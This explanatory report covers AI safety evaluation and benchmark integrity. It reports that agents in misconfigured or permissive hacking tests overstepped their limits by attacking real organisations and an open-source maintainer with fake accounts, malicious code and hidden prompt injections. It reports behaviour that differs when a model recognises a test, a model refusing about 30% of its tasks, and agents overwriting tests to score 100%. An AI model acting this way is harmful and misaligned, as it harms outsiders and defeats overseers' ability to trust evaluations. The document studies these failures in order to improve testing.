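Testers also need to know what reveals that a simulation is a test. The UK institute AISI took tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through its test software, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains. If a model identifies an ordinary task as a possible test only when the test software runs it, the environment is the problem. If the task itself causes this, it would probably do so in real use too, so the test may still be a fair guide to how the model behaves there.

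*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries to remove both kinds of clue. At each step, the simulator drafts several possible events, asks a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. For programming tasks, the researchers also put the model in a harness like those used after release. Combining the two techniques increased realism more than either did alone.

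Relying on the model's own opinion is a weakness because the model might not report everything it finds suspicious. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

### Tests that reached real people

A test connected to the live internet doesn't need imitation websites. But the people using the internet haven't agreed to take part, and the agents in a hacking test have been told to break into something.

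OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

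AISI also had an incident in July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what malicious users could do with them. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), covers 122 runs on two hacking challenges and lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), these actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

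In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It submitted the code, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and posted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Evaluation awareness may have made this test more dangerous. Mythos 5 correctly identified that it was being tested but misjudged which parts of its surroundings were real. One remedy would be to make this clear to models.

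Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test would have prevented the attack. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and added such evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

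A simple mistake about what was real therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human maintainer who uses Claude to write code would be just as likely to have such a file. All of the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

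These replays were safe because the model could not reach the internet, but that brought back the original difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
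| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test. Astra's result is also unclear, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

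Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing in the test is real. Mythos 5 also said that a real maintainer wasn't real, and some models make such claims in ordinary use. A result that shows no bad behaviour deserves less trust when the model has recognised the test, since it may have no such test to recognise when it is working for a customer.

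Safety tests should show the model as realistic an environment as possible, but its actions shouldn't affect the real world. Read-only access, as in OpenAI's tool simulator, lets the test environment reflect the real internet without letting the agent change anything there. Some realism is still lost, because when the agent messages a maintainer, the simulator has to invent the reply. That loss is easier to justify than experimenting on people without their knowledge.

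## What can the makers of a benchmark do to keep it useful?

A benchmark's makers can make gaming harder, though they can't stop developers from wanting a high score. They can decide who sees the questions, how often the questions change, how much a developer learns from each attempt and how carefully anyone checks the grading. Each of these measures has a drawback, usually that it costs money or makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

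### Keeping the questions secret

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that makers should hide a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) but publish its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does so).

The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university admissions, keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the test is over, and it has no product of its own to promote. Scale AI's private leaderboards are harder to trust because Scale also sells training data to developers, and that data may resemble its test tasks.

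AI test questions are also harder to keep secret than SAT questions. A student remembers a few questions at most, but anyone who tests a commercial model through its API sends the developer every question in full. The developer could keep them, so a test is only certain to be secret the first time one of that developer's models takes it.

Outsiders reran SWE-bench Pro to look for leaks, but they can't do that with a secret test. They also can't study the errors on particular questions or confirm that no developer has seen the questions. Publishing a sample, as the Remote Labor Index does, shows what the work is like but can't reveal faults in the rest of the test.

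### Do hidden tests last longer?

The case for private content rests on theory and examples. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for evidence in the public results of 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top five models score too close together to tell apart, and measure this with an index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

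The index is 1 when the scores are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more).

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that makers shouldn't rely on hidden test data alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, four picked at random would all remain unsaturated one time in 16, so even if none of the private ones had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. The study also measured how well benchmarks still separate the leading models, while secrecy is meant to prevent inflated scores. If models really master a task, a private test of it will saturate too.

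A test's size and age predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R. To stop huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had √n. Under this rule, a lead of 90% to 88% on 10,000 questions gets an index of 0.82 and counts as saturated, even though the lead is far too large to be luck. The figure of 29 is rough, because when they used the real number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed.

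Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of the same age. ARC-AGI is one example, though leading models have since nearly completed its first two sets of puzzles.

### Replacing the questions

Makers can also keep adding questions that are newer than a model's training data. LiveBench, a general test for language models, updates its questions every month from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems. An informal check in 2023 showed why this might matter. Among the easiest problems on the contest site Codeforces, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old ones and none of ten recent ones.

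Replacing the questions every month makes scores from different months hard to compare. Suppose one model scores 60% in March and a newer model scores 66% on September's questions. September's questions may be easier. If the March model scores 65% on them, the real gain is only one point. Checking this requires retesting old models, which costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn them. Keeping some questions from month to month also allows a comparison, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

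Benchmark makers can easily replace artificial tasks that a program can generate, and contest problems that other people write anyway. Replacing carefully checked realistic tasks takes a great deal of work. At 40 hours per task, replacing FrontierCode's 150 programming tasks every month would take nearly 40 people working full time.

New questions of the same type don't prevent training on the test task either.

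### Telling developers less

Scores reveal a little about a test even when its questions are secret. In Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, entrants submitted a list of predicted answers and saw a score precise to five decimal places. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to exploit these scores without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose each question has two possible answers. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and keeps the half or so that score above 50%. For each question, the entrant then picks the answer that most of those lists gave. Each list kept was right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, the final list should score about 61%, although it is still guesswork and would score 50% on new questions.

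The Ladder is a way of running a leaderboard that blocks this attack:

1. The organiser sets a margin, such as 1 point, and shows the entrant's first score.
2. The organiser scores each later entry on the hidden answers without revealing the result.
3. If the new score beats the displayed one by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
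4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again.

If an entrant's displayed score is 80% and their next entry gets 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%, so they can't tell whether the change helped. If the entry after that gets 81.4%, the leaderboard shows 81%.

Random guessing reveals very little under the Ladder. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven will beat all the earlier ones, even if any improvement counts, so the attacker has about seven lucky lists to combine instead of 500. By Blum and Hardt's formulas, when the number of entries rises from 100 to 10,000, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold, while the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by only about a quarter.

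Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, and the ranking barely changed. Because that competition had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it helps. They suggest that entrants who only check whether they have beaten their own best already behave as if the Ladder were in use. This may partly explain why later researchers found so little overfitting on Kaggle.

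The Ladder's drawback is that it hides small real improvements. In the version Blum and Hardt recommend, a new entry must beat the best one so far by one standard error of the difference between them. If the two get different results on a tenth of 4,000 questions, that margin is half a percentage point. On a benchmark with 113 long programming tasks, such as DeepSWE, two models that differ on a fifth of the tasks would need a gap of about 4 points. The Ladder therefore suits large sets of short questions much better than small sets of realistic tasks.

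The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer that entered many versions under different names, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would weaken the protection. The Ladder offers no protection when the questions are public and developers can score their own models.

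### Drawing the tasks at random

Even when scores are hidden, a developer can neglect everything a benchmark leaves out. To discourage this, Truong and colleagues propose in *Strategic Evaluation* that evaluators draw tasks at random from a hidden pool. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws one task, and a developer who can't predict it does best by improving at everything that might come up. This works only as well as the developer's guess about the pool, so a developer who expects only mathematics will still train for mathematics.

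A score based on one task is mostly luck. Drawing more tasks makes it more precise but reveals more of the pool each time. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from N possible tasks, the limit on the harm to society, as a share of its maximum, is

kt / (kt + N)

The evaluator can counter this by continually shifting the pool towards neglected tasks, for example after users report failures that the benchmark didn't predict. What the developer learned in earlier rounds then goes out of date. The table applies their formulas to 400 possible tasks whose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points.

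| Tasks drawn per round | Random error in the score (standard deviation) | Limit on harm after 50 rounds, fixed pool | Long-run limit if 10% of the pool shifts each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 33% | 9% |
| 32 | 7 points | 80% | 44% |

These are upper limits, and the actual harm could be much smaller. Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The harm kept growing with a fixed pool, but peaked and then fell with a shifting one. The "developer" in the simulation is a formula that divides a fixed amount of effort among eight skills, so the simulation checks the mathematics but isn't evidence of how companies behave.

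Drawing tasks at random is easiest when a maker has thousands of short ones. A maker with 100 expensive, realistic tasks would need to use more than four of them, which would quickly reveal the whole pool. Changing the pool is also slow in practice. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, Stanford University's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds every year.

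### Checking the test itself

None of these measures helps if the grader passes bad work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for tests of agents. Its two main requirements are that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that it passes only if it solved the task. More specific items include isolating the agent from the answers, clearing files left over from earlier tasks and freezing the test environment at release.

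"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applies a checklist for benchmark makers to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and all ten had gaps in what their makers reported. Some of the flaws were easy to find. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to leave the booking alone, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the makers put the tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%.

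The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one attack on databases, the grader counted the attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database had never run it. This had inflated agents' scores by 32.5 percentage points.

Sealing the environment lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro by 14 points. It is most useful for realistic tasks taken from past work and is hardly necessary for newly generated puzzles.

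Makers can find other faults by reading the records of agents' runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 records and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. Anyone who saw only the model's low score would have taken these refusals for a lack of ability.

Language models can now do much of this checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and programming (14.1%), and much higher in professional work (38.4%), medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Safety tests have more potential sources of error because they often depend on another model's judgement, whereas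 mathematics questions usually have a single numerical answer.

The auditor makes mistakes too. People who reviewed 56 of its major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, nearly a fifth of the tasks would have a major fault. The auditor also misses faults. Even with records of agents' runs, it fully identified only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed.

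Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. The human reviews are better evidence that the tasks were faulty than the rise in scores, since removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 findings.

Automated audits are cheap enough that benchmark makers have little excuse for skipping them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. The larger burden is the time experts need to decide which findings are right. Wang and colleagues, who use BenchJack to look for ways to cheat on benchmarks, also recommend that makers do this before testing any model.

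### Changing the kind of task

Sometimes a benchmark is sound but too easy. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual approach to reasoning tests had stopped working. It relied on text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours, and better than any model. Epoch recommends giving up at least one of these features.

The makers of a benchmark can add pictures to its tasks, as Epoch did with its furniture manual, or make the tasks longer. Epoch suggests having a model play a card game such as Magic: The Gathering repeatedly, to see whether the model improves with practice as people do. These tasks are artificial but take sustained work.

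Makers can also pose problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a program can check. No answer exists to leak into training data or turn up in a search, so makers don't need to keep the questions secret or cut off an agent's internet access. But such problems are hard to find, and some may be too hard for any model for years. A percentage score also means little when there are only a few very different problems, though Epoch points out that each solution is interesting in its own right. And each problem works only once, because a published solution can leak into training data.

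Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, also remain useful after a model beats the best human result, because a better model can still score higher. But these tasks can reward the wrong skill, as PostTrainBench did when the best strategy was to imitate a stronger model.

Makers who want realistic tasks can also accept that the results will be hard to grade and use judges who already grade such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. The organisers had refined these criteria over decades, and the problems were new. Epoch suggests trying the same with law review articles, short-story contests and the best-paper awards at machine-learning conferences.

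Entering models' work in human competitions, or submitting it to editors and prize juries, uses a standard that people outside AI already accept, but it gives very few results. The Olympiad has six problems a year, too few to tell two good models apart. Editors and juries also have limited time, and they would have to agree to read work by machines. If developers could submit hundreds of entries and publicise only the winner, a prize would have the same weakness as Chatbot Arena.

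### When remedies get in each other's way

Makers of generated puzzles can replace every question, keep the grading exact and publish their method, with little conflict between these aims. The main remaining weakness is that developers can generate the same kind of puzzle for training. Realistic tasks are harder to replace, so their makers have to rely more on secrecy, sealed environments and audits, which often conflict with one another.

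Keeping a test private makes its faults harder to find, because fewer people can look for them. If the makers use a commercial model to audit the test, they send the questions and answers to one of the developers the test is meant to judge. They can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own computers, though that model may be worse at finding faults.

Freezing the environment conflicts with keeping it realistic and up to date. Some tasks in OSWorld, the desktop-computer benchmark, used live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Saved copies of the websites would have prevented this, but an agent that does well on old copies may struggle with the current sites.

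Limited feedback makes it harder for developers to learn from their models' failures and for outsiders to check whether the grader was fair. If they see only an occasional new best score, they can't tell which tasks a model failed.

A benchmark's makers can keep the current questions private and still allow some outside inspection by publishing each set when a new one replaces it. Outsiders can then check the old questions and try to reproduce the old results. However, they will find any faults only after people have relied on the scores, and each release will give developers new practice material that closely resembles the next test.
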